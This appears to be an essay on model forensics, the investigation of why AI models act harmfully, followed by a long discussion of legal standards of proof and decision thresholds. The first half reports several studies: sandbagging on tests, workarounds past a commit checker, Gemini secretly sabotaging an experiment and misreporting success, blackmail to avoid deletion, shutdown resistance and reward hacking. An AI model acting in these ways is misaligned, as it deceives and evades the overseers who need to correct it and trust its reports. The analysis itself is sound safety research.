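Model forensics is the investigation of why an AI model took a harmful or suspicious action. Investigators can restore the situation the model was in, change one detail and see what the model does. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, they need at least the full message history and a snapshot of the files. These may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, because nobody can exactly reproduce their responses.

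*Model Incrimination*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a two-step procedure for model forensics, which was earlier called model incrimination. The investigator first reads the model's chain of thought for hypotheses about why it acted, then tests them, mainly by changing the prompt or the environment and rerunning the model. The chain of thought is only a source of hypotheses because it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, as *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) notes.

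Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's act, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments. Independence matters because ten experiments that all assume the model has not noticed it is in a test could all be wrong if it has noticed.

Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz applied these methods to a case of whistleblowing. They asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to surveil and target a population. The model added its concerns to the email in 65 per cent of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with routine content, it never added concerns.

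Ethical concern was clearly part of why the model acted. Removing the ethical content lowered the disclosure rate to 35 per cent, a drop roughly three times as large as that from any other single change. With the content held constant, however, the model disclosed its concerns in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, 29 per cent of those to a reporter, 23 per cent of those to a regulator and 11 per cent of those to landlords. A model that cared only about ethics would probably have told the regulator at least as readily as the board. Singh and Kroiz concluded that the recipient's financial stake in the company was also a cause.

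The same experiments showed a weakness in changing one detail at a time. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden had little effect at first, but produced a notable drop once the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern. The model's own explanations were not much help. It endorsed many motives at once, and it did not cite the ethical content most often, even though that content had the largest effect.

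### Kimi K2 Thinking takes a shortcut

*Model Incrimination* uses six environments as practice cases, each with a model doing something concerning that could have an innocent cause. In one, DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperforms on a maths test. In another, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking avoids work on a coding task. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* outlines how the Kimi K2 Thinking investigation went.

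The user asks Kimi to set up a type checker, which looks for places where code handles the wrong kind of data, to run before every commit to a library. Kimi must then commit one small file, but the checker blocks the commit because the library already contains a great many type errors. Kimi can either fix them all first or violate the prompt by using a workaround. It uses a workaround in 13 per cent of runs. In its chain of thought, Kimi often mentions how much work fixing the errors would be, or claims that its own approach is more proper than the user's.

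The investigators first tested whether Kimi was avoiding effort or had made a mistake. If it was avoiding effort, it should use the workaround less often when there was less to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. If it mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes say so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

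They then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. They reasoned that if Kimi knew, it would try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose the scope of a review of its work. A narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would catch it. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing all the errors.

The essay concludes that the laziness was real but finds no substantial evidence of misalignment. The investigators had good evidence of the act and fairly good evidence of a purpose, because Kimi's behaviour changed with the amount of work as they had predicted. They neither established knowledge nor ruled it out, since Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of reviews, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. *Model Incrimination* likewise reports only limited confidence that Kimi did not believe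 it was going against the user's wishes.

The third-person question is also less reliable than it looks. In another experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking could cheat by reading a file that contained a secret number. It called this legitimate 80 per cent of the time when asked about its own run, but never when asked about the same conduct in the third person. Its answers about somebody else's shortcut may therefore be a poor guide to how it judged its own.

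The paper's other main finding is that reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, was strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. The same cheating may therefore need different explanations in different models.

### Evidence that a model knew

A model can recognise a harm when asked about it but never consider it while acting. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that make bookings by operating a computer. In the harmful tasks, a fact about a person made the requested booking harmful, as a peanut allergy might when ordering a meal. Each task also had a nearly identical harmless version. When shown the same pages and asked for a judgment, models that wrote a chain of thought before answering said to stop on 90 to 97 per cent of the harmful tasks and 9 to 15 per cent of the harmless ones. But when agents worked without a chain of thought, they never mentioned the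 crucial fact before confirming the booking in 98.8 per cent of the harmful runs.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who would have seen the danger if asked, but never thought about it, is at most negligent. A model's ability to recognise a danger when asked about it separately is therefore weak evidence that it knew what it was doing when it acted. The same problem arises in a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead his investors and deleted a $35,000 payment to the founder from a spreadsheet. In a similar run, the model saw that the figures were misleading and refused to send them. GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise the deception, but it may not have done so when it helped the founder.

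Investigators can also question a model during the task. *SEAM* replayed one model's runs up to the last page before the booking and asked whether the action on the page should go ahead. Asking this lowered the rate of harmful bookings by only 5.3 percentage points without a chain of thought and 11.5 with one.

Kimi K2 Thinking reacted very differently to a similar intervention described in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. It was asked to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general. It often wrote the practice set into the prompt instead, but stopped when the software made it record after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay attributes the original behaviour to poor judgment. That may be right, but Kimi could also have inferred from the repeated question that somebody was watching for this kind of cheating.

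Concealment is better evidence of knowledge, because a model has little reason to hide something it thinks its users want. Lynch and colleagues found a clear example in a simulated AI laboratory, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was working on an experiment to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The project's records showed that Gemini had objected and that the project lead had overruled it. Gemini wrote that cancelling the job would alert the team and that "the key, then, is to intervene subtly". It then replaced a data file with zeros so that the experiment would change nothing, and reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted the substitution only when the project lead asked direct questions.

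Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention in one of its 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures, partly because they had refined the scenario by trying it on Gemini and one other model. In 12 runs, Gemini remarked that the situation might be a test. It hid its interference in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight. This difference is too small to settle whether the suspicion affected concealment.

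The transcript is strong evidence that Gemini knew its act was unwanted. It is weaker evidence that Gemini had a goal of its own, because the researchers had written the earlier objections into the project's history, and Gemini may have been continuing a role they gave it.

However, Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without authorisation in 13 of its 20 runs and told the team every time. A model that openly overrides people may still know that they disagree, so Kimi's failure to choose the narrow review is only modest evidence that it thought its workaround was acceptable.

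### Evidence of a goal of its own

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a formal test of whether a system intended an outcome. Roughly, an investigator guarantees the outcome by other means and checks whether the system still acts the same way. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) gives the example of a user who tells GPT-4 that he is having a heart attack and is told to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 changes its advice when it learns that an ambulance is already on the way, it intended him to call one.

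For the train operator, the test is whether he would have thrown the switch if a collision were already certain. If his only purpose was to stop the brakes from tripping, he would still have had a reason to throw it, but if his purpose was to cause a collision, he would not have needed to.

The test depends on knowing how the system understood its situation. In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-4 translated instructions involving the explosive C-4, but stopped translating them when the researchers mentioned C-4 in the prompt. This change could mean that GPT-4 hadn't recognised the subject until then, or that it had recognised it all along and the new wording changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

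*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten suspicious behaviours that, it argues, turned out to have benign explanations. In one example, models in tests blackmail people who threaten to delete them, apparently to preserve themselves. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 per cent. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the chain of thought had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

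These results make a spontaneous drive for self-preservation less likely, but they don't mean the blackmail was a mistake. A model can respond to a nudge and still know that nobody wants it to blackmail people. The remaining 18 per cent also needs an explanation.

The benign explanation is more convincing for shutdown resistance. Models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or comply with the shutdown. Once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. If they had resisted out of a strong desire to keep running, they should have continued even then.

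A third example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers sometimes attribute this to a change in the model's character. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether innocuous training could have a similar effect. They trained a small model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Training on a separate dataset of scatological material produced a rate of 4.52 per cent. A study that reports a rate of 6 per cent after harmful training may therefore have found little more than the effect of unusual training data.

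Even the measured rate of a behaviour can depend on how it is scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers using different AI judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. An investigator therefore cannot establish the act before settling what counts as the behaviour.

Some of the essay's ten explanations are benign only in a limited sense. Gemini models sometimes recognised that a test was looking for a particular bad action and took it deliberately, which looks more like role-play than malice but is not an accident. Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive steps because its drive to complete the user's task outweighed the risks, which is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake.

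### The dispute over o3

Investigators can also accept confusion too readily as an explanation. In an arithmetic test that Singh and Kroiz studied, according to the documentation, a model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would be trained to lose its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes underperformed on purpose. The researchers suspected that the models were reading the documentation as a request to score badly. They tried to clarify this without telling the models to do their best, for example by adding a note in the file's change history that models should not see the deployment thresholds. Both models stopped underperforming, and the researchers initially wrote that ambiguous instructions fully explained the behaviour.

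A researcher who had worked on an earlier, more extensive study of o3 objected in the comments. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the score had other consequences. The researcher argued that if o3 had mistaken a stated consequence for an instruction, the other consequences should have had the same effect. The reply was that the prompt itself mentioned deployment, so only a consequence involving deployment would create a confusing conflict. The researcher then presented results from prompts without that wording, and many of them still showed the pattern.

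Those defending the post accepted that these results answered their objection. They had already withdrawn their strong conclusion about o3, but stood by the one about R1. The critic also claimed only that at least some of o3's underperformance came from avoiding the consequences.

He also argued that investigators can almost always find some change to a prompt that removes bad behaviour, and then call the model confused. The other side answered that they had designed their changes to target confusion, developed them on R1, and applied them to o3 without further searching. That is a good defence against the charge that they kept trying changes until one worked. But as with the C-4 translation, a change that stops a behaviour does not by itself show which reason for the behaviour it removed. The comparison of consequences was more informative about o3 because the results would differ under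 the two explanations.

### Evidence that it would happen again

A single incident reveals little about disposition, so researchers look for the same behaviour in different settings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models satisfy the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose. Its eight settings include coding and non-coding tasks, some requiring a single answer and others a long sequence of actions. Every frontier model tested did this in varied domains, and Grok 4 had some of the highest rates. Repeating the behaviour across domains is much better evidence of a general tendency than a high rate on one test.

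A tendency learned in training can also carry over only partly to other settings. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120b on coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both learned to cheat reliably and behaved similarly outside training, for example by cheating in a test against the chess engine Stockfish. But they sometimes missed shortcuts obvious to the researchers, and generally did not try very hard.

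Both models had learned to cheat on the same tasks, but GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first, while Kimi did not. An investigator who relied on the chain of thought would therefore find it much easier to prove knowledge against GPT-OSS.

### Three levels of evidence

Gupta and colleagues argue that many studies of human-like misalignment, such as deception or self-preservation, make claims their evidence does not support. They propose three levels of evidence and suggest what each level could justify.

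| Level | What the evidence establishes | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | How often a model does something, in a given setting and under a given scoring method | Monitoring, further investigation, disclosure in the model's documentation |
| Functional | That the behaviour consistently has a safety-relevant effect in a plausible setting | A stronger case for restricting deployment or for outside regulation |
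| Causal-mechanistic | That a specific factor causes the behaviour, after tests of other explanations | Safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) that must hold in new conditions |

The paper treats any claim about intent as unsupported unless there is causal-mechanistic evidence for it. On this view, behavioural evidence can establish the act but not the knowledge or purpose behind it. Functional evidence concerns the harm done, so a company could use it to restrict a dangerous model without deciding what the model meant to do.

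Researchers don't have to reach the levels in order, and they can sometimes reach the third without looking inside a model, because an experiment can identify a prompt condition as the cause. The blackmail experiment, for instance, is causal evidence that one instruction greatly raised the rate of blackmail, but not about whether the model wished to survive.

A model's internal activity can also mislead investigators. Gupta and colleagues tested two detectors meant to recognise deception from this activity and found that the detectors often raised false alarms when the model was being sarcastic or reciting a deceptive line as an actor might. They prefer experiments like one from 2024, in which researchers removed an internal feature that seemed to control refusals and confirmed that the model stopped refusing harmful requests, while its general abilities barely changed.

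Some critics reply that waiting for strong evidence could be disastrous if the risk is catastrophic, and point out that industries demanded such evidence to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify precautions, but object to presenting it as conclusive.

### Whether models have motives at all

Model forensics assumes there is a motive to find. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* sets out an objection to this, which it credits mostly to Jack Lindsey. One part of a model's network might drive a behaviour while another registers disapproval of it, and the model might have a belief at one word of its output but not at the next. The underlying language model may also influence what the assistant does in ways the assistant character is unaware of. If Claude blackmails somebody in one test, that may not mean Claude is unethical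 in general.

The essay replies that a motive can be any simple, easily described factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across varied contexts. By this definition, calling Kimi lazy means the amount of work a task involves predicts when Kimi will take shortcuts. Investigators can test that prediction without assuming that Kimi has a unified self or feels reluctant.

This reply handles purpose and disposition well but makes them hard to separate. A model that does something harmful in only one unusual situation has no motive in this sense, even if its chain of thought contains a goal and a plan. A court would take a written plan seriously no matter how unlikely the defendant was to repeat the crime.

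The reply helps less with knowledge. Misalignment depends on what the system knew when it acted, and there may be no clear answer to whether it knew of the user's objection if one part of the network registered the objection while another produced the act. Shah and colleagues, who count even a learned instinct as knowledge, would probably say the system knew. The *Model Penal Code* has no grade for such a case, because it assumes that a defendant has one mind.

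## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

Someone who suspects a pilot or an AI system of meaning harm can act and risk a false positive, or do nothing and risk a false negative. If they can estimate roughly how bad each mistake would be, they can work out how probable harmful intent must be for acting to be the better choice.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, A the cost of a false positive and B the cost of a false negative. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

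- Acting is a mistake only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A.
- Not acting is a mistake only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is p × B.
- Acting is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × A is less than p × B.
- Adding p × A to both sides gives A < p × (A + B), so acting is cheaper when p is greater than A / (A + B).

If a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a false positive is ten times worse, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If a false negative is ten times worse, it falls to 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

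Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, credits the idea to John Kaplan and Alan Cullison, legal scholars who reached it independently in the late 1960s. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the formula from Kaplan's 1968 article as 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is the same as A / (A + B) with different letters. As Kaye (1987) points out in *Apples and Oranges*, two jurors who hear the same evidence may arrive at different probabilities, but the threshold depends on the losses from each kind of error, not on either juror's beliefs.

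The same reasoning appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found that a twelve-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, and sent him to a training school for eighteen months, extendable to six years. When the boy's lawyer objected that the proof did not exclude reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but answered, "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases and that a child accused of a crime is entitled to the same protection.

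Justice Harlan's concurrence explained why standards differ. He reasoned that a court can only form a belief about what probably happened and will sometimes be wrong, so the choice of standard should reflect how bad each kind of error is. In a suit over money, a mistaken verdict for one side is normally no worse than one for the other, which makes preponderance appropriate. Convicting an innocent person is far worse than freeing a guilty one, so criminal courts need a higher standard. Harlan cited Kaplan's article in a footnote but did not quantify how much worse a wrongful conviction is.

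In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court chose clear and convincing evidence as the standard for involuntarily committing someone to a mental hospital. It reasoned that preponderance is enough in private disputes over money because society has "a minimal concern with the outcome". Kaplow quotes this passage in *Burden of Proof* (2012) and observes that it might lead one to wonder why civil litigation exists. The Court's explanation also doesn't fit the formula, which gives a threshold of 50 per cent whenever the two errors are equally bad, whether both are trivial or both are ruinous.

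### A pilot whom the airline should ground and a court should acquit

In a hypothetical case, an airliner drops 2,000 feet at night while the captain is alone in the cockpit, then levels off. The captain says he knocked the controls while reaching for his headset. The first officer thinks he tried to crash and lost his nerve. The airline's safety manager, who knows both men, thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the first officer is right.

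Grounding the captain for two months would cost about $60,000 in pay and cover, which is wasted if he is telling the truth. Suppose that if he did try to crash and keeps flying, there is a one in ten chance that he tries again before anyone stops him, and that a crash would cost $1 billion. The expected cost of wrongly leaving him in the cockpit is $100 million. The threshold for grounding him is therefore a probability of 60,000 / 100,060,000, or about 0.06 per cent. At a probability of 5 per cent, the expected cost is $57,000 if he is grounded and $5 million if he keeps flying.

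A prosecutor charges the captain with attempted murder on the same evidence. If convicting an innocent man is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the jury needs to be about 91 per cent sure of his guilt to convict. If the jurors also put the probability that he is guilty at 5 per cent, they should acquit him. The airline should still ground him, even though its safety manager thinks he probably did nothing wrong.

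A threshold of 0.06 per cent looks far too low, since a malicious rumour might meet it. It is this low partly because $60,000 is too small for A. Other pilots may see what happened and stop reporting their own mistakes or seeking help for depression. Adding $1 million for that harm raises the threshold to about 1 per cent. The safety manager should still ground the captain, but would no longer ground somebody over a rumour with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true.

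### When correct decisions also have costs

Kaplan's formula leaves out the value of a correct decision. Tribe added it in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) by measuring each error against the correct decision in the same case, though he thought enthusiasts greatly exaggerated the use of mathematics in law. A becomes the difference in value between wrongly convicting an innocent person and rightly acquitting him, and B becomes the difference in value between wrongly acquitting a guilty person and rightly convicting him.

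Jellema takes an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who gives a correct conviction a value of 1, a correct acquittal 0, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. A false conviction is still ten times worse than a false acquittal, but A is now 10 and B is 2, because acquitting a guilty person also loses the benefit of convicting him. The threshold falls from 91 to 83 per cent. Jellema reports that thresholds range from 55 to 95 per cent among proposals with the same ten-to-one starting point, depending on what they assume about correct verdicts.

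Whether one error is "ten times worse" than another also depends on where the scale's zero is set. Subtracting 10 from each of Lillquist's values leaves the threshold at 83 per cent, because the differences between them have not changed, but a false conviction now scores −20 and a false acquittal −11, which makes it less than twice as bad. The psychologist Michael DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, compares such values to temperatures. Twenty degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as ten, because zero on that scale is arbitrary. The simple formula can be used when the two correct decisions are about equally good, or when A and B already stand for differences.

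### What judges think the standards mean

In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Daniel Fatico had pleaded guilty and faced a longer sentence if he belonged to an organised crime family. To help decide how strongly the government had to prove his membership, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York surveyed its own judges. Ten replied. Two of them declined to put numbers on the intermediate standards, and one of those two also gave none for reasonable doubt.

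| Standard | Judges who gave a figure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 10 | just over 50% | 51% |
| Clear and convincing | 8 | 60% | 75% |
| Clear, unequivocal and convincing | 8 | 65% | 90% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 9 | 76% | 95% |

The median for reasonable doubt was 85 per cent, and only one judge reached the 91 per cent that a ten-to-one cost ratio would give. The same formula gives the cost ratio implied by each answer. The judge who said 76 per cent implicitly treated a false conviction as about three times as bad as a false acquittal, and the judge who said 95 per cent treated it as nineteen times as bad. One judge required 90 per cent for "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence but only 85 per cent for reasonable doubt, which is meant to be the higher standard.

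Ten judges from one district are a small sample, but an earlier survey that the court cited found even more disagreement. Almost a third of the judges surveyed equated reasonable doubt with 100 per cent, another third said 90 or 95 per cent, and most of the rest said 80 or 85. A threshold of 100 per cent makes sense only if acquitting a guilty person does no harm, and a judge who applied it literally could never convict anyone. More than half of the judges put preponderance between 60 and 75 per cent, well above the 50 per cent that defines it.

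Jurors may be no more precise. *Vargas v. Keane*, a 1996 decision of the federal Second Circuit appeals court, includes a survey in which the average probability needed to convict ranged from 79.4 to 93.9 per cent, depending on how the judge worded the instruction. The sample was too small to support firm conclusions, as the opinion notes.

Some scholars welcome the vagueness. Lillquist argues that criminal law covers everything from murder to making burglary tools, and that a loose phrase lets jurors demand more proof where an error would do more harm. But jurors may weigh the harms badly, or two courts may treat identical cases differently. Precise-sounding words may not help much. One experiment that Jellema cites found that telling jurors to require "very likely" or "extremely likely" guilt produced essentially the same verdicts. The Supreme Court officially favors fixed standards. In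 a 1982 case about parental rights, it said it "never has approved case-by-case determination" of the standard, since the parties need to know beforehand who bears the risk of error.

### A ratio of costs is not a ratio of errors

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Many lawyers have concluded from this that jurors should convict only when they are 91 per cent sure. DeKay showed that a court following this rule will not necessarily free about ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts, although many lawyers have also concluded that it will.

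*Fatico* contains a version of the mistake. The court wrote that a 95 per cent standard means that "we would rather have" twenty guilty people go free than more than one innocent person convicted. A 95 per cent threshold implies that one false conviction is about as bad as nineteen false acquittals, but how many of each occur also depends on who comes to trial and how well the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent.

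Four hypothetical towns each try 1,000 people. Jurors in every town correctly judge the probability that a defendant is guilty. They convict if it is at least 91 per cent and acquit otherwise.

| Town | Guilty and innocent defendants | Share of guilty facing strong evidence | Share of innocent facing strong evidence | Guilty acquitted | Innocent convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 and 100 | 80% | 2% | 180 | 2 |
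| Second | 500 and 500 | 80% | 2% | 100 | 10 |
| Third | 250 and 750 | 80% | 2% | 50 | 15 |
| Fourth | 900 and 100 | 99% | 20% | 9 | 20 |

Courts in all four towns apply the right standard. The first three towns have equally good evidence and differ only in whom their prosecutors charge. In the first, where nine in ten defendants are guilty, courts free 90 guilty people for each innocent person they convict. In the second, the ratio is ten to one, which happens to match Blackstone's, and in the third it is about three to one. In the fourth town, the evidence catches nearly all the guilty but also implicates a fifth of the innocent, and courts convict more than twice as many innocent people as they free guilty ones.

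A real legal system could not check its own ratio anyway. Laudan (2015), in *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent*, finds more than two dozen careful studies of false convictions but almost no well-designed studies of how often courts acquit guilty people.

According to DeKay, Harlan did not make this mistake. Harlan said, correctly, that a lower standard would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones, but he did not claim that reasonable doubt guarantees any particular ratio between the two errors.

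A legal system that could count its errors would still need a way to compare them. Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, imagines two policies whose results are known for certain. The first acquits 1,300 guilty people and convicts 385 innocent ones, while the second acquits 1,572 guilty people and convicts 101 innocent ones. Cullerne Bown says the law has no agreed rule for choosing between them, and proposes a measure borrowed from research on search engines.

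Blackstone's ratio, used as a target, can't decide between the two policies, since the first frees about three guilty people per false conviction and the second about sixteen. We can choose between them by weighting each error by how bad it is. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the first policy's errors are as bad as 5,150 false acquittals and the second's are as bad as 2,582, so the second is much better. Cullerne Bown distrusts Kaplan's approach, partly because it ignores correct verdicts, but here that omission would matter only if correct convictions were worth much more than correct acquittals.

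### Effects on what people do next

Kaplow objects that the formula takes the cases before a court as given, when the rule changes how people behave. The prospect of liability deters harmful acts, but the risk of mistaken liability also discourages harmless and useful ones, as when doctors avoid difficult patients for fear of being sued. Kaplow would set the evidence requirement where it best balances deterrence against this chilling effect. He finds that the right level depends on factors "almost entirely distinct" from those behind the usual standards.

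The deterrent and chilling effects vary a lot between settings. The risk of losing his licence will hardly deter a captain who intends to die in a crash, but honest captains may well hide a depression that could ground them. An airline therefore has more reason to worry about chilling than about deterrence, whereas deterrence probably matters more with tax fraud.

Kaplow also doubts the standard explanation for the criminal threshold, that a defendant has so much to lose. High stakes can make false acquittals worse too, and multiplying both A and B by a hundred leaves A / (A + B) unchanged. Defending a high threshold requires showing that A is larger relative to B, which Harlan simply presented as society's judgment. Kaplow adds that stricter proof can, in plausible settings, increase the number of false convictions. This could happen if people felt safer and took up a lawful activity that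 is easily mistaken for a crime, since more innocent people would then risk accusation.

One possible reply is to include these effects in A and B, as the safety manager did by adding $1 million for pilots who might stop seeking help. Tribe expected a lawmaker designing a system of trials, rather than a juror deciding one case, to use a model like Kaplan's, and a lawmaker can consider behaviour outside the courtroom. But including these effects answers only part of the objection, because a rule that changes who commits crimes and who avoids lawful activities also changes the mix of people who come to trial. The lawmaker therefore has to predict behaviour as well as assign values to the errors.

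Those predictions would be hard to make. Courts do not know how many guilty people they acquit, and know even less about the harmless things people avoided doing for fear of a lawsuit. Kaplow's defenders could fairly answer that leaving an effect out amounts to assuming it is zero, which is also a guess.

Others will object on principle that people should go to prison because of what they did, not because convicting them would usefully influence strangers. Tribe argued that mathematical methods conflict with important values of this kind even when they would make trials more accurate. This is a serious objection to Kaplow's approach in criminal trials, but it has much less force when nobody is being punished. Kaplow separates rules that regulate future conduct from rules that punish past acts. He considers the first kind much closer to medicine, where a doctor weighs what a treatment would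 do for a sick patient against what it would do to a healthy one.

### Preventing harm instead of punishing it

An airline grounds a pilot to prevent a crash, and some legal systems detain people to prevent them from committing crimes. Jellema works through the calculation for a hypothetical form of such detention, which sends repeat violent offenders to a treatment centre for up to two years if they are likely to seriously harm someone.

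Many people think a guilty person deserves the harm he suffers in prison, so the court need not count that harm against imprisoning him. But the person in the treatment centre has served his sentence for past crimes, or will do so separately, and loses two more years for something he has not done. That loss counts against detaining him even if the prediction is right.

Jellema starts with the psychologist John Monahan's suggestion that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times worse than detaining a harmless one. This ratio gives a threshold of about 10 per cent, which Jellema considers far too low for two years' detention. Monahan was writing about holding people for three days to prevent a killing. Jellema revises the values because the detention here is much longer and most violence is not murder.

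| Outcome | First attempt | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Detain a dangerous person | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| Detain a harmless person | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Release a dangerous person | −1 | −1 |
| Release a harmless person | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting threshold | about 10% | about 52% |

In the revised version, A is 0.7. B is 0.65 because releasing a dangerous person spares him the harm of detention. If detaining a dangerous person did him no harm, B would be 1 and the threshold would be only 41 per cent.

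Jellema calls this method reflective equilibrium. One proposes values, calculates the threshold that follows, and revises either the values or the threshold, whichever seems less reasonable. A sceptic could say that this merely adjusts the values until they produce the threshold one wanted. The calculation still has some use, because anyone who dislikes a threshold of 52 per cent has to say which of the four values is wrong.

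People disagree sharply about those values. Jellema cites a study of views on the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought restraining someone unnecessarily was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. Under the formula, the threshold is over 99 per cent for the former patient and 12.5 per cent for the psychiatrist. In another study, judges chose thresholds from 1 to 56 per cent for short involuntary commitments.

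So a preventive aim does not automatically justify a low threshold. If only the two errors are counted, the thresholds in Jellema's examples range from 9 per cent for three days' detention to prevent a killing to 91 per cent for two years' detention to prevent an assault that leaves the victim mostly unhurt. A brief measure against a very large harm, such as grounding a pilot on full pay or suspending an AI system for a few days, belongs at the low end of that range or below it. Regular reviews lower the threshold further by limiting how long a false positive lasts. Ending the pilot's career would need much stronger evidence, even if the airline's aim were still to protect passengers.

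### Waiting for more evidence

Criminal courts in most countries must choose between two verdicts. In *Need Verdicts Come in Pairs?*, Laudan (2010) thinks lawyers have accepted this arrangement without much examination. Outside court, a decision-maker can often postpone the choice and look for more evidence. Doctors constantly have to decide whether to wait. For example, a 1980 medical paper that DeKay cites is about whether to "biopsy, treat, or wait" when a patient may have herpes encephalitis, a brain infection.

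Suppose the railway must decide whether to dismiss the train operator who switched off his automatic train stop, and he may have lied when he said the device was faulty. Dismissing him would cost $1 million if he was honest, mostly in his lost earnings, and keeping him would cost $3 million in expected accidents if he lied. The threshold for dismissal is therefore a 25 per cent chance that he lied. If the railway thinks the chance is 40 per cent, dismissing him now has an expected cost of $600,000, compared with $1.2 million for keeping him.

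A laboratory could test the device for $150,000, including the operator's pay while he stays at home. If the test would settle the question, the railway should order it, because $150,000 is less than the expected cost of the better immediate choice. The same comparison replaces the single threshold with two. The railway should keep him without a test if the probability is below 5 per cent, and dismiss him without one if it is above 85 per cent, because the expected cost of that choice is then under $150,000. Between the two thresholds, it should order the test.

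Few tests are this decisive. If this one had a 50 per cent chance of an inconclusive result, it would save the railway half as much on average, and the range in which it was worth buying would shrink to between 10 and 70 per cent. A test would be worth nothing if none of its possible results could change the decision.

Delay may also be dangerous. If the operator kept driving during the test, he might cause an accident, and the expected harm from waiting would rise with the probability that he lied. Suspending him on pay removes most of this danger and costs little. Likewise, the airline in the earlier example can ground the captain within hours and spend the next two months finding out what happened, so it need not choose between ignoring him and ending his career.

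Waiting also tends to be worth more when the first estimate rests on very little evidence. Kaye compares a coin that lands heads six times in ten tosses with one that lands heads 600,000 times in a million. The best estimate of the chance of heads is 60 per cent for both, but ten more tosses could easily change it for the first coin and would barely affect it for the second. Neil Cohen wanted courts to make this kind of confidence part of the standard of proof. Kaye rejects this, arguing that it confuses two ideas of probability. But the amount of evidence behind an estimate still bears on whether to gather more.

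Civil courts may penalise a party for not getting better evidence. In a well-known puzzle, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. The organiser sues one spectator and offers no other evidence. There is a 50.1 per cent chance that this person sneaked in, which is more likely than not, yet hardly anyone thinks the organiser should win. Kaye's explanation is that the organiser could easily have got better evidence, and a court may hold the failure against him. If he could not have got better evidence, Kaye is not at all sure that he should lose.

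## Weighing the evidence against the threshold

The airline grounded its captain because it saw a 5 per cent chance that he had tried to crash the plane, and it now has two months to find out whether he did. It should raise or lower that probability as it gathers evidence, using Bayes' theorem to calculate by how much.

### Updating by odds

The theorem is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5 per cent is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, states the theorem in this form:

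prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

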